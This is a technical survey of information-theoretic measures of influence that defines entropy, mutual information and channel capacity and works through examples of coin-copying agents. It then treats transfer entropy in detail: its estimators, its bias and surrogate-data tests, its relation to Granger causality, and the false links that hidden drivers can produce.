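# Information-theoretic measures of influence and empowerment: transfer entropy, total correlation, partial information decomposition and empowerment

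## What the four measures ask and the information theory they share

Information-theoretic measures of influence express, in bits, how strongly one agent's behaviour is related to another's behaviour or to the state of the world. An agent is anything that picks among actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Transfer entropy measures how much one agent's past improves a prediction of another agent's next move. Total correlation measures how strongly the members of a whole group depend on one another. Partial information decomposition splits the information that several agents give about a target into information that only one agent gives, information that every agent gives, and information available only from the agents together. Empowerment measures how much an agent could change what it later senses. All four build on the theory of communication that Claude Shannon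 published in 1948.

If two agents, A and B, each choose 0 or 1 in every round, "A influences B" can mean that A's past choices help an observer predict B's next one. It can mean that B would choose differently if somebody made A choose differently. It can mean that A determines B's choice only jointly with others, as when B plays 1 exactly when A and a third agent, C, disagree. Or it can mean that A is able to change B's choices, whether or not it ever does.

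A can easily influence B in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose A and B both obey the same radio announcement, with A acting one round earlier. A's choices then predict B's perfectly, but forcing A to play 0 would not change what B does. Suppose instead that B copies A's last move, but A plays 1 in every round. B then also plays 1 in every round, and a record of the game shows no evidence of A's influence. Finally, suppose A and C each choose by tossing a fair coin, and B plays 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. Knowing A's choice alone doesn't help an observer guess B's, but A's and C's choices together determine it.

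Below, A is the source (the agent or variable whose influence is being measured) and B is the target, which A may influence.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values of X, and the base-2 logarithm puts the result in bits. *Empowerment*, a survey of that measure by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), also describes entropy as the average surprise at seeing the outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, because most tosses land heads, as expected. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits.

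The figure of 0.469 appears again in the binary symmetric channel, a standard example of a noisy connection. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* introduces it with a faulty disk drive that flips each stored bit with a fixed probability of 10 percent. The same channel can connect two agents. A tosses a fair coin and plays the result, and B copies A but makes a mistake in one round out of ten. Both play 0 in 45 percent of rounds, both play 1 in another 45 percent, and each of the two kinds of mismatch occurs in 5 percent.

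Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about B that remains for someone who knows A:

H(B|A) = −Σ p(a,b) log₂ p(b|a)

Whatever A plays, B matches it with probability 0.9. An observer who has seen A's move is therefore exactly as uncertain about B as about the bent coin, so H(B|A) = 0.469 bits. Mutual information is the difference that seeing A makes:

I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A) = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b))]

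B plays 0 and 1 equally often, so H(B) is 1 bit and the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The formula is symmetric, so B's move also gives 0.531 bits about A's, even though B does the copying.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence puts a price on a wrong assumption. If the true probabilities are p and somebody assumes q, then

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

is the number of extra bits per toss that a code built for q uses up. Somebody who takes the bent coin for a fair one pays 0.531 bits per toss. Somebody who takes a fair coin for the bent one pays 0.737, so the order of the two arguments matters. Mutual information is a special case, in which p holds the actual joint probabilities of A and B and q holds the probabilities they would have if the two agents acted independently.

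Conditional mutual information is the mutual information that remains once the observer knows a third variable:

I(A;B|C) = H(B|C) − H(B|A,C)

Conditioning on another variable, C, can lower or raise the mutual information between A and B. If C tosses a fair coin and both A and B copy the result, I(A;B) is 1 bit, but I(A;B|C) is 0 because an observer who has seen the coin learns nothing more about B from A. If A and C instead toss independent fair coins and B plays 1 only when they disagree, I(A;B) is 0, but I(A;B|C) is 1 bit because anyone who knows C's toss can work out B's move from A's.

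### Channel capacity

Mutual information depends partly on how A plays. In the 10 percent channel, the noise always leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about B's move, so the mutual information is H(B) − 0.469. If A plays 1 in nine rounds out of ten, B plays 1 in 82 percent of rounds, H(B) drops to 0.680 and the mutual information to 0.211 bits. If A plays 1 every time, B's moves vary only because of B's own mistakes, and the mutual information is 0.

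Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the best case:

capacity = max over p(a) of I(A;B)

H(B) reaches its maximum of 1 bit when A plays 0 and 1 equally often. The channel's capacity is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per round, and it stays the same even when A plays only 1s.

A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. MacKay describes a crude way to reduce errors, in which the sender repeats every bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote. This lowers the error rate from 10 percent to about 3 percent, at a third of the original speed. Cleverer codes do better, but none can bring the error rate close to zero while carrying more than the channel's capacity of 0.531 bits per use.

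### Values for single events

All the quantities so far are averages over many rounds. The contribution of one round is the log ratio

log₂ [p(b|a) / p(b)]

which many authors call the pointwise or local value. When B copies A correctly, the ratio gives log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 bits. When B slips, it gives log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.322 bits. A negative value means that A's move misled the observer, who after seeing it gave a lower probability to what B then did. Weighting the two values by how often they occur gives 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531, the mutual information again. The average over the true probabilities can never fall below zero, although single rounds can.

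Local values show which parts of a record contain the information. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, calculated local transfer entropy for cellular automata, rows of cells that all update by one fixed rule. In the automaton called rule 54, transfer one cell to the right averaged only 0.080 bits. The local values were close to zero across the regular background. They were high along gliders, small patterns that travel across the background, when transfer was measured in the direction the gliders moved.

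One can also average over A's moves while keeping B's outcome fixed. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, build their method on this quantity, which they call specific information: the average reduction in surprise at that outcome. When A plays 1 in nine rounds out of ten, knowing A's move gives 0.096 bits about the outcome "B plays 1", which an observer already expected, and 0.737 bits about the rarer outcome "B plays 0". Williams and Beer work outcome by outcome because two sources can give the same amount of information on average but about different outcomes.

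### Observing and intervening

A second process can produce the same record. C tosses a fair coin in private, B copies C exactly, and A copies C with a mistake in one round out of ten. A and B again agree in 90 percent of rounds and each plays 0 and 1 equally often, so the joint frequencies and the mutual information of 0.531 bits are the same as for the noisy copier. But if somebody intervenes and sets A's move to 1, the noisy copier plays 1 with probability 0.9, whereas the agent who copies C still plays 1 with probability 0.5. We therefore cannot tell from a record of A's and B's moves, however long, which process produced it.

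Lizier and Prokopenko distinguish how much knowing the source helps to predict the target from how much changing the source alters the target. Measuring the second requires an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of recording the value it takes on its own. A common notation marks a value set this way with a hat, so p(b|a) is the probability of b among rounds where A played a, and p(b|â) is the probability of b when somebody makes A play a.

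Interventional probabilities can go into the same formulas. In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) used Judea Pearl's theory of causal networks to define an "information flow", which has the structure of mutual information but puts hats on the source to mark interventions. For the noisy copier, the flow from A to B is 0.531 bits and the flow from B to A is 0, since intervening on B does not affect A's coin. Where both agents copy C, the flow is 0 in both directions. *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) proposes using the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the target under two different interventions on the source. Comparing B when A is set to 1 with B when A is set to 0 gives 2.536 bits for the noisy copier and 0 where both agents copy C.

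A real effect can also leave no statistical trace. In an example from Ay and Polani, a variable W takes the value 0 or 1 at random, X and Y each copy it, and Z is 1 only if X and Y differ. X and Y are always equal, so Z is always 0, and the conditional mutual information between W and Z given Y is also 0. But if someone holds Y fixed and switches W, X changes with W and Z changes with X, so the information flow is 1 bit.

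Sometimes observation is enough. If C is the only common cause of A and B, and the record includes it, the adjustment

p(b|â) = Σ p(b|a,c) p(c)

recovers the effect of an intervention from passive data. With C driving both agents, the probability that B plays 1 when somebody sets A to 1 works out as 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is correct. The formula needs every relevant combination of a and c to occur in the record, as Lizier and Prokopenko point out. Had A copied C without any mistakes, no round would ever show A at 1 and C at 0, and p(b|a,c) would have no data behind it. Agents who follow their instructions faithfully are for this reason harder to study by observation than erratic ones.

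### Where the four measures came from

Each measure applies one of these definitions to a particular problem. Total correlation is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, transfer entropy is a conditional mutual information, partial information decomposition divides up a mutual information, and empowerment is a channel capacity.

Watanabe proposed total correlation in 1960 to extend mutual information beyond two variables. It is the sum of the members' individual uncertainties minus the uncertainty of the group as a whole, and it is zero when the members act independently. For two agents it equals their mutual information, and it has no direction whatever the size of the group. Its other names include multiinformation and integration. Williams and Beer object that it gives a single total for all dependence without showing how that dependence is spread among the members.

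Transfer entropy came from physics forty years later. Researchers had tried to give mutual information a direction by delaying one of two signals, and Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, explained why this is unreliable. Suppose A and B both alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. A's last move predicts B's next one perfectly, so the delayed mutual information is 1 bit, but B's own last move predicts it just as well. Transfer entropy counts only what A's past adds to the prediction from B's own past, which here is nothing. Schreiber simulated a chain of simple equations, each feeding the next, and at one coupling strength the whole chain fell into a two-step rhythm, where mutual information was 1 bit and transfer entropy was zero. He also applied the measure to the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient and found more transfer from heart to breath than from breath to heart, but noted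 that both signals might be responding to a common trigger, as when two agents copy C.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, wanted a single quantity that an animal or robot would do well to increase whatever its task. They chose the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what it later senses. Here the target B is the agent's own sensor reading, which may or may not register what other agents do. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same sensation has zero empowerment, while one that can reliably bring about either of two states it can tell apart has 1 bit. Capacity is a maximum over all the ways the agent might act, so it doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. Salge and colleagues specify that the channel consists of interventional probabilities, and that observed data can replace them only where one can rule out common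 causes and reverse influence.

Partial information decomposition is the newest of the four measures. Interaction information, an older measure for three or more variables, is sometimes negative, and Williams and Beer traced this to its mixing of two opposites, redundancy and synergy, which their decomposition separates. If B copies A while C does nothing relevant, A's information about B is unique. If A and C both always match B, the information is redundant, because either one alone provides it. If A and C each toss a fair coin, and B plays 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, the one bit they jointly provide about B is entirely synergistic. Most cases mix these kinds, and measuring each requires a redundancy function, a formula for the redundant part that determines the others.

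In the table below, "actual" means dependence in behaviour that took place. Such dependence does not by itself imply causation, since two agents who both copy C are strongly dependent even if neither influences the other.

| Measure | Question | Data needed | Actual or potential influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total correlation | How strongly do the members of a group depend on one another? | Joint records of all members; the order of rounds does not matter | Actual, without direction |
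| Transfer entropy | How much does A's past add to B's own past in predicting B's next state? | Time series of both A and B, in order | Actual, with direction |
| Partial information decomposition | Which information about B comes from one source only, from each source alone, or only from sources together? | Joint records of the sources and B, and a chosen redundancy function | Actual, divided among sources |
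| Empowerment | How much could an agent's actions change what it later senses? | The probability of each later sensor state for every available action or action sequence, from a model or from interventions | Potential |

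## Calculating and estimating transfer entropy

Schreiber derived transfer entropy from the cost of leaving A out of a prediction. Suppose an observer predicts B's next state, b′, from B's last k states, written together as b. If A makes no difference to B, then learning A's last l states, written a, leaves the probabilities as they were:

p(b′|b) = p(b′|b,a)

If this equation is false, the Kullback-Leibler divergence gives the price, in bits, of relying on it. The average price over all the pasts that A and B can have is the transfer entropy:

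T(A→B) = Σ p(b′,b,a) log₂ [p(b′|b,a) / p(b′|b)]

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the sum splits into two conditional entropies. Their difference is a conditional mutual information, with B's past as the third variable:

T(A→B) = H(B next|B past) − H(B next|B past, A past) = I(B next; A past|B past)

Conditional mutual information is symmetric in its first two arguments. Andrews, Kontras and colleagues (2026) note in *ATEMPO* that the direction of transfer entropy therefore comes only from choosing which agent supplies the past and which supplies the next state.

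### A copier who is one round late

Suppose A repeats its last choice with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches, while B plays whatever A played one round earlier. A influences B, but not the other way around.

Lagged mutual information compares one agent's current move with the other's next move. A's current move determines B's next one, which gives 1 bit from A to B. The value from B to A is also positive, even though B cannot affect A. B's current move is the same as A's previous move, which came two rounds before A's next move. These two moves of A's agree if A repeats twice or switches twice, with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. This leaves 0.680 bits of uncertainty about A's next move, so B's current move gives 1 − 0.680 = 0.320 bits about it.

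Transfer entropy excludes what an agent's own past already reveals about its next move. B copies A's moves one round later, so B also repeats its last move nine times out of ten, and an observer who knows that move still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about B's next one. Knowing A's last move removes all of that uncertainty, so the transfer entropy from A to B is 0.469 bits. In the other direction, A's last move leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about A's next one. Knowing B's last move as well doesn't reduce this, because it only repeats an older move of A's, and A's next move depends on nothing before its last. The transfer entropy from B to A is therefore 0.469 − 0.469 = 0 bits.

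About 70 percent of the 0.469 bits comes from the tenth of rounds in which A has just switched, each of which contributes log₂(1/0.1) = 3.322 bits. When A has just repeated itself, its move confirms what the observer expected of B and contributes only log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits. If A switched only once in a hundred rounds, transfer entropy would drop to 0.081 bits, although B would copy A as faithfully as before.

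### Schreiber's coupled maps

Schreiber tested the measure on chains of 100 sites in which influence runs one way by construction. A site's next value depends on its own current value and, with weight ε, on the value of the site before it:

x(next) = f(ε · x(previous site) + (1 − ε) · x)

For one chain, Schreiber chose the tent map, in which f(x) is 2x below 0.5 and 2 − 2x from 0.5 upwards. He recorded only whether each value was above or below 0.5, so each site produced a sequence of 1s and 0s. Without coupling, each site behaves like a fair coin. With weak coupling, a site is slightly more likely to produce a 1 next if its current value differs from that of the preceding site in the chain, and a 0 if the two values match. Neither site's state alone helps predict the next value, so lagged mutual information is zero even in the direction of the influence.

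Schreiber calculated that for small ε, transfer entropy in the direction of coupling should be α²ε²/ln 2 bits, and ten runs of 100,000 steps matched this curve with α = 0.77. At ε = 0.05 that is only 0.002 bits. In the opposite direction, transfer entropy was consistent with zero. If the transition probabilities change by a factor of 1 ± αε, as Schreiber assumes, expanding transfer entropy for small ε gives half his expression. The curve still matches the runs because α was fitted to them, but 0.77 is not the true size of the change in the probabilities.

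The second chain used the Ulam map, f(x) = 2 − x², with continuous values and couplings from 0 to 1. Transfer entropy against the direction of coupling was consistent with zero at every coupling strength. Near a coupling of 0.18, where the chain settles into a two-step cycle, lagged mutual information was positive in both directions and hardly distinguished the driving site from the driven one. Near 0.82, where the chain settles into a fixed state, both measures were zero.

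Büth, Acharya and Zanin (2025) repeated both experiments to validate the software package *infomeasure*. They obtained α = 0.760 ± 0.003 for the tent maps and the same one-way pattern for the Ulam maps. Unlike the original, the code in infomeasure's *Schreiber’s TE Article* subtracts an estimate of the bias and, for the Ulam maps, counts neighbours within a distance of 0.3 instead of 0.2. Because the results agree with Schreiber's despite these changes, they are slightly stronger evidence than an exact rerun would be.

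### Granger causality

Transfer entropy is closely related to Granger causality, an older measure from economics. Testing whether A "Granger-causes" B involves fitting two linear regressions that predict B's next value, one from B's past alone and one from the pasts of both agents. Granger causality is the natural logarithm of the first regression's error variance divided by the second's. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that, if all the variables are jointly Gaussian, this equals exactly twice the transfer entropy in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.443 bits).

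The proof uses the entropy of a Gaussian variable, ½ log₂(2πeσ²), which depends on nothing but the variance σ². When one such entropy is subtracted from another, the constants cancel. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) gives the result in bits:

T(A→B) = ½ log₂ (error variance without A's past / error variance with it)

For example, suppose B's next value is half its own last value, plus half of A's last value, plus noise of variance 1, and A's values are independent draws of variance 1. Predicting B from its own past alone leaves an error of variance 1.25, with 1 from the noise and 0.25 from A. Adding A's past to the prediction leaves only the noise, with variance 1. The transfer entropy is therefore ½ log₂ 1.25 = 0.161 bits, and the Granger causality is ln 1.25 = 0.223.

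A stationary Gaussian process is necessarily linear, so nonlinear extensions of Granger causality can't reveal anything more in such data, as *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) points out. Other data can contain influence that a linear regression misses. Suppose A tosses a fair coin every round, and in the next round B plays 1 if their previous moves differed and 0 if they matched. All the regression coefficients are zero, and so is the Granger causality, but the transfer entropy is 1 bit. Barnett and colleagues note that non-zero Granger causality implies non-zero transfer entropy even without the Gaussian assumption. A regression is therefore a quick first test on a short record, but failing to find Granger causality doesn't rule out transfer entropy.

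### States, histories and delay

With recorded data, the probabilities are unknown and the analyst has to choose what counts as a state. When agents pick among a few moves, the analyst can count the moves directly. For prices, positions and brain signals, the analyst must either sort the values into bins or use an estimator for continuous data.

Binning requires a lot of data. *A simple test for causality in complex systems* (2020) sets the number of bins per variable at about N^(1/(D+1)), where N is the length of the record and D is the number of values that describe one observation. With b′, b and a, D is 3, so a record of 10,000 steps allows ten bins per variable, or 1,000 cells with an average of ten observations each. A record of 1,000 steps allows only five or six bins per variable. Barnett and Bossomaier (2012), in *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio*, warn that estimates from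 simple binning may not move steadily towards the correct value. Schreiber notes that as the bins shrink, transfer entropy approaches a finite limit if the coupling is noisy but grows without bound if it is deterministic.

Another option is to replace the values with their order, for instance by recording only whether a signal rose or fell. This makes the estimate less sensitive to noise but discards the size of every movement. The choice of encoding still matters when using neural networks. In *Embedded Polygon Symbolic Transfer Entropy (EPSTE)* (2026), networks with identical designs and training performed very differently depending on how the signal was encoded.

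B's history must be long enough to contain what B's past reveals about its next move. With no history at all, the calculation for the late copier returns the spurious 0.320 bits from B to A. Too long a history has its own cost. If each agent has m possible moves and both histories have length k, bringing in A's past adds

d = (m − 1) · mᵏ · (mᵏ − 1)

probabilities to estimate, according to Barnett and Bossomaier. For two moves, d is 2 with a history of one round, 12 with two rounds, 56 with three and 992 with five. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) describes the same trade-off: a short history can miss the causal structure, and an unnecessarily long one makes the estimate more variable. Barnett and Bossomaier suggest the Akaike or Bayesian information criterion for choosing k. Both criteria reward a model for predicting the record well and penalise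 it for each extra parameter.

Transfer entropy also depends on the delay we choose. Suppose B copies A three rounds late, with A as persistent as before. If we pair B's next move with A's move one, two, three or four rounds earlier, the transfer entropy is 0.122, 0.211, 0.469 or 0 bits, respectively. The maximum is at the true delay, and *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) reports a proof that this holds for pairs of processes. The shorter delays also give positive values because A's neighbouring moves are similar, so a positive value at one delay doesn't show that the influence takes that long.

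Andrews and colleagues instead lengthen A's history one round at a time and measure how much the transfer entropy increases at each step. In the same example, the increases are 0.122, 0.090, 0.258 and 0 bits, with the largest again at three rounds. These increases add up to the full transfer entropy, whereas values for separate delays count shared information repeatedly.

All these calculations pool rounds from different times, so they assume that B follows the same rule throughout. If that rule changes during an experiment but the experiment can be repeated, one can instead pool data from the same moment in each repetition, as *Efficient transfer entropy analysis of non-stationary neural time series* (2014) does for brain recordings.

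### Choosing an estimator

When there are only a few discrete moves, transfer entropy is usually estimated with the plug-in estimator, which replaces each probability in the formula with the corresponding frequency in the recorded data.

Kernel estimators handle continuous values by counting how many observations lie within a distance r of each observation, and assign higher probability where there are more neighbours. The result depends on r. In Schreiber's heart and breath data, the estimates for both directions fell to zero at small r because too few observations had neighbours. In the Ulam experiment, Schreiber excluded neighbours fewer than 100 steps apart in time, since values close in time tend to be close in size even without coupling.

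Nearest-neighbour estimators let the distance adapt to the data. The best-known one bears the initials of Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (KSG). For every round, it finds the distance to the K-th nearest neighbour when all of b′, b and a count. It then counts how many rounds lie within that distance when one compares only b, only b′ and b, or only b and a. With these three counts written n(b), n(b′,b) and n(b,a), the estimate in nats is

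T ≈ ψ(K) + average of [ψ(n(b) + 1) − ψ(n(b′,b) + 1) − ψ(n(b,a) + 1)]

where ψ, the digamma function, is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Using one distance for all three counts lets some of their errors cancel. *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (2025) treats K as a trade-off, in which a small K lowers the bias and a large K the variance. The main weakness is long histories, because the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of values that describe an observation.

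Several kinds of neural estimator try to avoid this problem, and Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2025), in *TENDE*, list where the earlier ones fall short. Estimators that maximise a lower bound on the divergence can need exponentially large datasets. Estimators that compare two prediction errors avoid that difficulty, but some of them turn continuous data into categories and others assume a particular shape for the distribution. (For text, a language model's word probabilities can play the part of the predictions.)

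Their own method, TENDE, uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It adds random noise to B's next value and trains a network to estimate that noise, sometimes with A's past as an input and sometimes without. If A's past is irrelevant, the two noise estimates are the same. Otherwise their squared difference, suitably weighted and added up over all noise levels, gives the divergence in Schreiber's formula. TENDE needs a new network for every combination of history lengths. ATEMPO, the method of Andrews and colleagues, hides a varying part of the histories during training, so that a single network can handle every combination and every position in the recording.

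Andrews and colleagues compared these estimators on simulated systems. The error column below covers seven systems whose true transfer entropy they knew. The last two columns give the share of time windows in which each method ranked the correct delay first. They come from three systems of 8,000 steps in which the delay changed from two steps to five halfway through.

| Estimator | Average error in transfer entropy | Correct delay, 125-step windows | Correct delay, 1,000-step windows |
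|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (NPEET) | 56.0% | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Counts of ordinal symbols (PCMI) | 55.1% | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Neural, difference of entropies (NJEE) | 32.9% | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Neural, classifier (CCMI) | 24.0% | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| Neural, diffusion (TENDE) | 16.3% | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| Neural, lower bound (MINE) | 11.9% | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Neural, diffusion, one network for all settings (ATEMPO) | 8.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

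The nearest-neighbour estimator gave the least accurate values but was the best of the methods that used only 125 steps at a time. ATEMPO's perfect score is not comparable with the others because the method trained on all 8,000 steps and used the windows only for averaging. When Andrews and colleagues retrained a version of it on each 125-step window, it ranked the right delay first in 6 percent of them. The results also come from the developers of one of the methods, who tested it on systems they describe as approximately Gaussian with a single informative dimension. The results support using nearest neighbours for a short record, and a neural estimator for a long one if the size of the transfer entropy matters and not just its presence.

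Real data give a weaker test because the true transfer entropy is unknown. Andrews and colleagues used weather records to test whether forecasts improve when a model receives the past hours that ATEMPO ranks highest. Across 300 stations, these hours reduced one forecasting model's squared error by 6.10 percent, compared with 3.00 percent for randomly chosen hours. For a second model, the reductions were 10.21 and 8.53 percent, so most of that gain did not come from using transfer entropy to select the hours.

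The choice of estimator can change a scientific conclusion. Büth and colleagues applied three estimators to brain recordings from 14 people with schizophrenia and 14 without. With all three, transfer entropy peaked at a delay of about 15 samples, or 60 milliseconds. But the ordinal estimator gave substantially higher transfer entropy in the people without schizophrenia, the nearest-neighbour estimator gave almost no difference between the groups, and the kernel estimator gave differences without a clear pattern. The ordinal result agrees with earlier studies, but that alone does not make it correct. If a result appears with only one estimator, researchers need to explain what that estimator detects that the others miss.

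### Bias and surrogate data

Transfer entropy estimated from counts cannot be negative, so chance fluctuations push it above zero even when the agents ignore each other. Suppose A and B choose their moves by tossing separate coins. B's nine moves are 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 0, and A's first eight are 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0. This gives eight cases in which we know both agents' last moves and B's next one.

B's last move was 0 in four of the cases and 1 in the other four. In each group, B went on to play 0 twice and 1 twice, so without A's moves, the uncertainty about B's next move is 1 bit. In the four cases where B had just played 0, B's next move happens to match A's last move every time, so knowing A's move leaves no uncertainty. In the other four, knowing A's move leaves the uncertainty at 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits, so the estimated transfer entropy from A to B is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits, even though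 the two agents have no connection.

Surrogate data reveal the problem. We leave B's record alone, shuffle A's moves and repeat the calculation. Shuffling destroys any relation between A and B but keeps the number of 0s and 1s, so whatever transfer entropy remains is due to chance. Four 0s and four 1s have 70 possible orders, few enough to go through them all:

| Estimated transfer entropy | Number of orders |
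|---|---|
| 0 bits | 18 |
| 0.311 bits | 32 |
| 0.5 bits | 16 |
| 1 bit | 4 |

The average over all 70 orders is 0.314 bits. Twenty of them give at least the observed 0.5 bits, so a value that high occurs by chance 29 percent of the time. Even the maximum of 1 bit would occur in 5.7 percent of shuffles, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold, so the test could not have confirmed an influence of any strength on a record this short.

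Subtracting the surrogate average gives what *On the Practical Estimation and Interpretation of Rényi Transfer Entropy* (2026) and others call effective transfer entropy. Here it is 0.5 − 0.314 = 0.186 bits, which is closer to the true value of zero. The subtraction removes the average bias but not the random error in the particular record, so it doesn't replace the test.

Barnett and Bossomaier proved that when the true transfer entropy is zero, 2N times the plug-in estimate in nats approaches a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom as the record gets longer. Here N is the number of usable rounds and d is the number of extra probabilities given earlier. The average bias is then d/(2N) nats. For two binary agents with histories of one round, 1,000 rounds give an average bias of 0.0014 bits, and only estimates above 0.0043 bits are significant at the 5 percent level. The 0.002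 bits of the weakly coupled tent maps would usually go undetected in such a record, so Schreiber had good reason to use 100,000 steps.

Longer histories make the bias much larger. With three rounds of history, the formula gives an average bias of 0.040 bits for the same 1,000 rounds. Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, simulated binary series with this history length and divided the estimated transfer entropy by the uncertainty that remains about B's next value once B's own past is known. When heavy noise left almost no real relation between the series, this ratio was about 0.05 at 1,000 steps and about 0.35 at 100 steps.

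Kirkley proposes a correction that needs no shuffling. It treats transfer entropy as the number of bits saved in describing B's moves to somebody who already knows A's past. But the sender must first describe how A's past relates to B's moves, and the usual formula leaves out the length of this description. Kirkley subtracts that length to get the reduced transfer entropy. A negative value means that using A's past makes the total message longer, and Kirkley takes a positive value as significant.

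Kirkley's main simulations, on series of 40 to 10,000 steps, support the correction, but it offers little protection against chance patterns in very short records. For the two coin-tossers above, the reduced value is +0.184 bits, and it is positive for 52 of the 70 possible orders of A's moves. A positive value means only that the message gets shorter, perhaps by a bit or two in total. The correction does not limit how often chance patterns produce a positive value.

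Multiple comparisons add to the risk of false findings. Kirkley also analysed hourly air quality at 18 stations in Hong Kong, which form 306 ordered pairs. Shuffle tests at the 5 percent level gave 93 links between stations, although about 15 would be expected even if no station's past helped to predict any other's. Dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons left 32 links, and reduced transfer entropy gave 20. The stricter threshold is 0.00016, and estimating a p-value that small takes more than 6,000 shuffles per pair. Kirkley ran 1,000, which can show only that no shuffle matched the observed value.

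A plain shuffle also breaks up the order of A's own moves. If A tends to play the same move for long stretches, shifting A's whole record by a random number of rounds is safer, because it keeps the stretches and destroys only their alignment with B's moves.

### Conditioning on other agents

When the record includes a third agent, C, one can ask what A's past adds to the pasts of both B and C. This is conditional transfer entropy:

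T(A→B|C) = H(B next|B past, C past) − H(B next|B past, A past, C past)

Suppose C tosses a coin every round, A copies C one round late and B copies C two rounds late. A's last move always equals B's next one, so the transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit. Conditioning on C's last two moves reduces it to 0. Conditioning on C's last move alone leaves it at 1 bit, because B's next move depends on the toss before that. The conditioning therefore has to include C's moves at least as far back as C's influence reaches. If C was not recorded, no estimator or shuffle test can correct for the omission.

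Conditioning on other agents can also reveal influence. If B's next move depends only on whether A's and C's coins differ, the transfer entropy from A to B is 0 bits without conditioning on C and 1 bit with it, so both versions are worth calculating. *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008) calls the version that leaves out the other agents apparent transfer entropy and the version that conditions on all of them complete transfer entropy.

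How much conditioning matters depends on the network. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) derives exact values for Gaussian processes on three kinds of network. In one-way chains and loops, ordinary transfer entropy was positive only where a direct link existed. In branching trees, where several nodes respond to the same parent, it was also positive between many nodes that had no direct link.

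However, each added agent leaves fewer observations for each combination of past moves. With five other binary agents and one round of history, there are 128 combinations, or about eight observations per combination in a record of 1,000 rounds. The number of extra probabilities rises from 2 to 64, and the average bias rises from 0.0014 to 0.046 bits. In a large group, conditioning first on the agents most likely to drive both A and B is more practical than conditioning on everyone at once.

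### Software

Büth and colleagues listed the available packages and their latest updates as of May 2025. JIDT, written in Java, handles discrete and continuous data and had last been updated that month. The Python package dit handles discrete data and had last been updated in April 2025. TRENTOOL, a Matlab toolbox that searches for suitable history lengths and runs shuffle tests, had last been updated in November 2017, and the Transfer Entropy Toolbox, which handles binary series, in June 2013.

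The Python package infomeasure offers estimators based on counts, kernels, nearest neighbours and ordinal patterns through the same commands, along with effective and conditional transfer entropy and shuffle tests. It processed series of 100,000 steps in under a minute on an ordinary computer, so running several estimators on the same record is feasible. Andrews and colleagues have published ATEMPO's code with a script for users' own data. In their tests, a single ATEMPO training run took about 5.8 minutes and covered the same combinations of history lengths as 18 TENDE runs, each of which took about as long.

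## When transfer entropy is not causal influence

Even when calculated from exact probabilities, transfer entropy can differ from the effect A has on B. Schreiber designed it to ignore correlations due to a common history or a common input, and many researchers have since used it to look for causes. *Copula Entropy* (2025), a review, calls it "model-free and applicable to any cases of causal discovery". *Building causation links in stochastic nonlinear systems from data* (2025) warns against reading it as a direct description of a physical mechanism, because a cause missing from the analysis cannot appear in the result. Transfer entropy can also differ from causal influence for other reasons.

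### A hidden driver

In the earlier example where A copies C's coin one round late and B copies it two rounds late, the transfer entropy from A to B is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the maximum with two possible moves. But if somebody makes A play 1 in every round, B still copies C and plays 1 half the time.

Schreiber's remedy, conditioning on a known common driver, works only if the observer has recorded C. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* warns that an unmeasured third variable can produce transfer entropy where no causal interaction exists. A longer record doesn't help, because the estimate only gets closer to 1 bit.

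The same thing happens in less tidy systems. *Shortcomings of transfer entropy and partial transfer entropy* (2020) describes a simulation of five variables in which the first affects the second after two steps and the third after three. The second and third have no effect on each other. With records of 2,048 steps, transfer entropy indicated a link from the second to the third in 100 percent of runs, and from the third to the second in 80 percent, although the third responds later. The likely reason is that the first variable's values are partly predictable from its earlier ones, so the third variable's delayed response still helps predict the second. Knowing which of two agents reacts first is therefore not enough to rule out a false link caused by a hidden driver.

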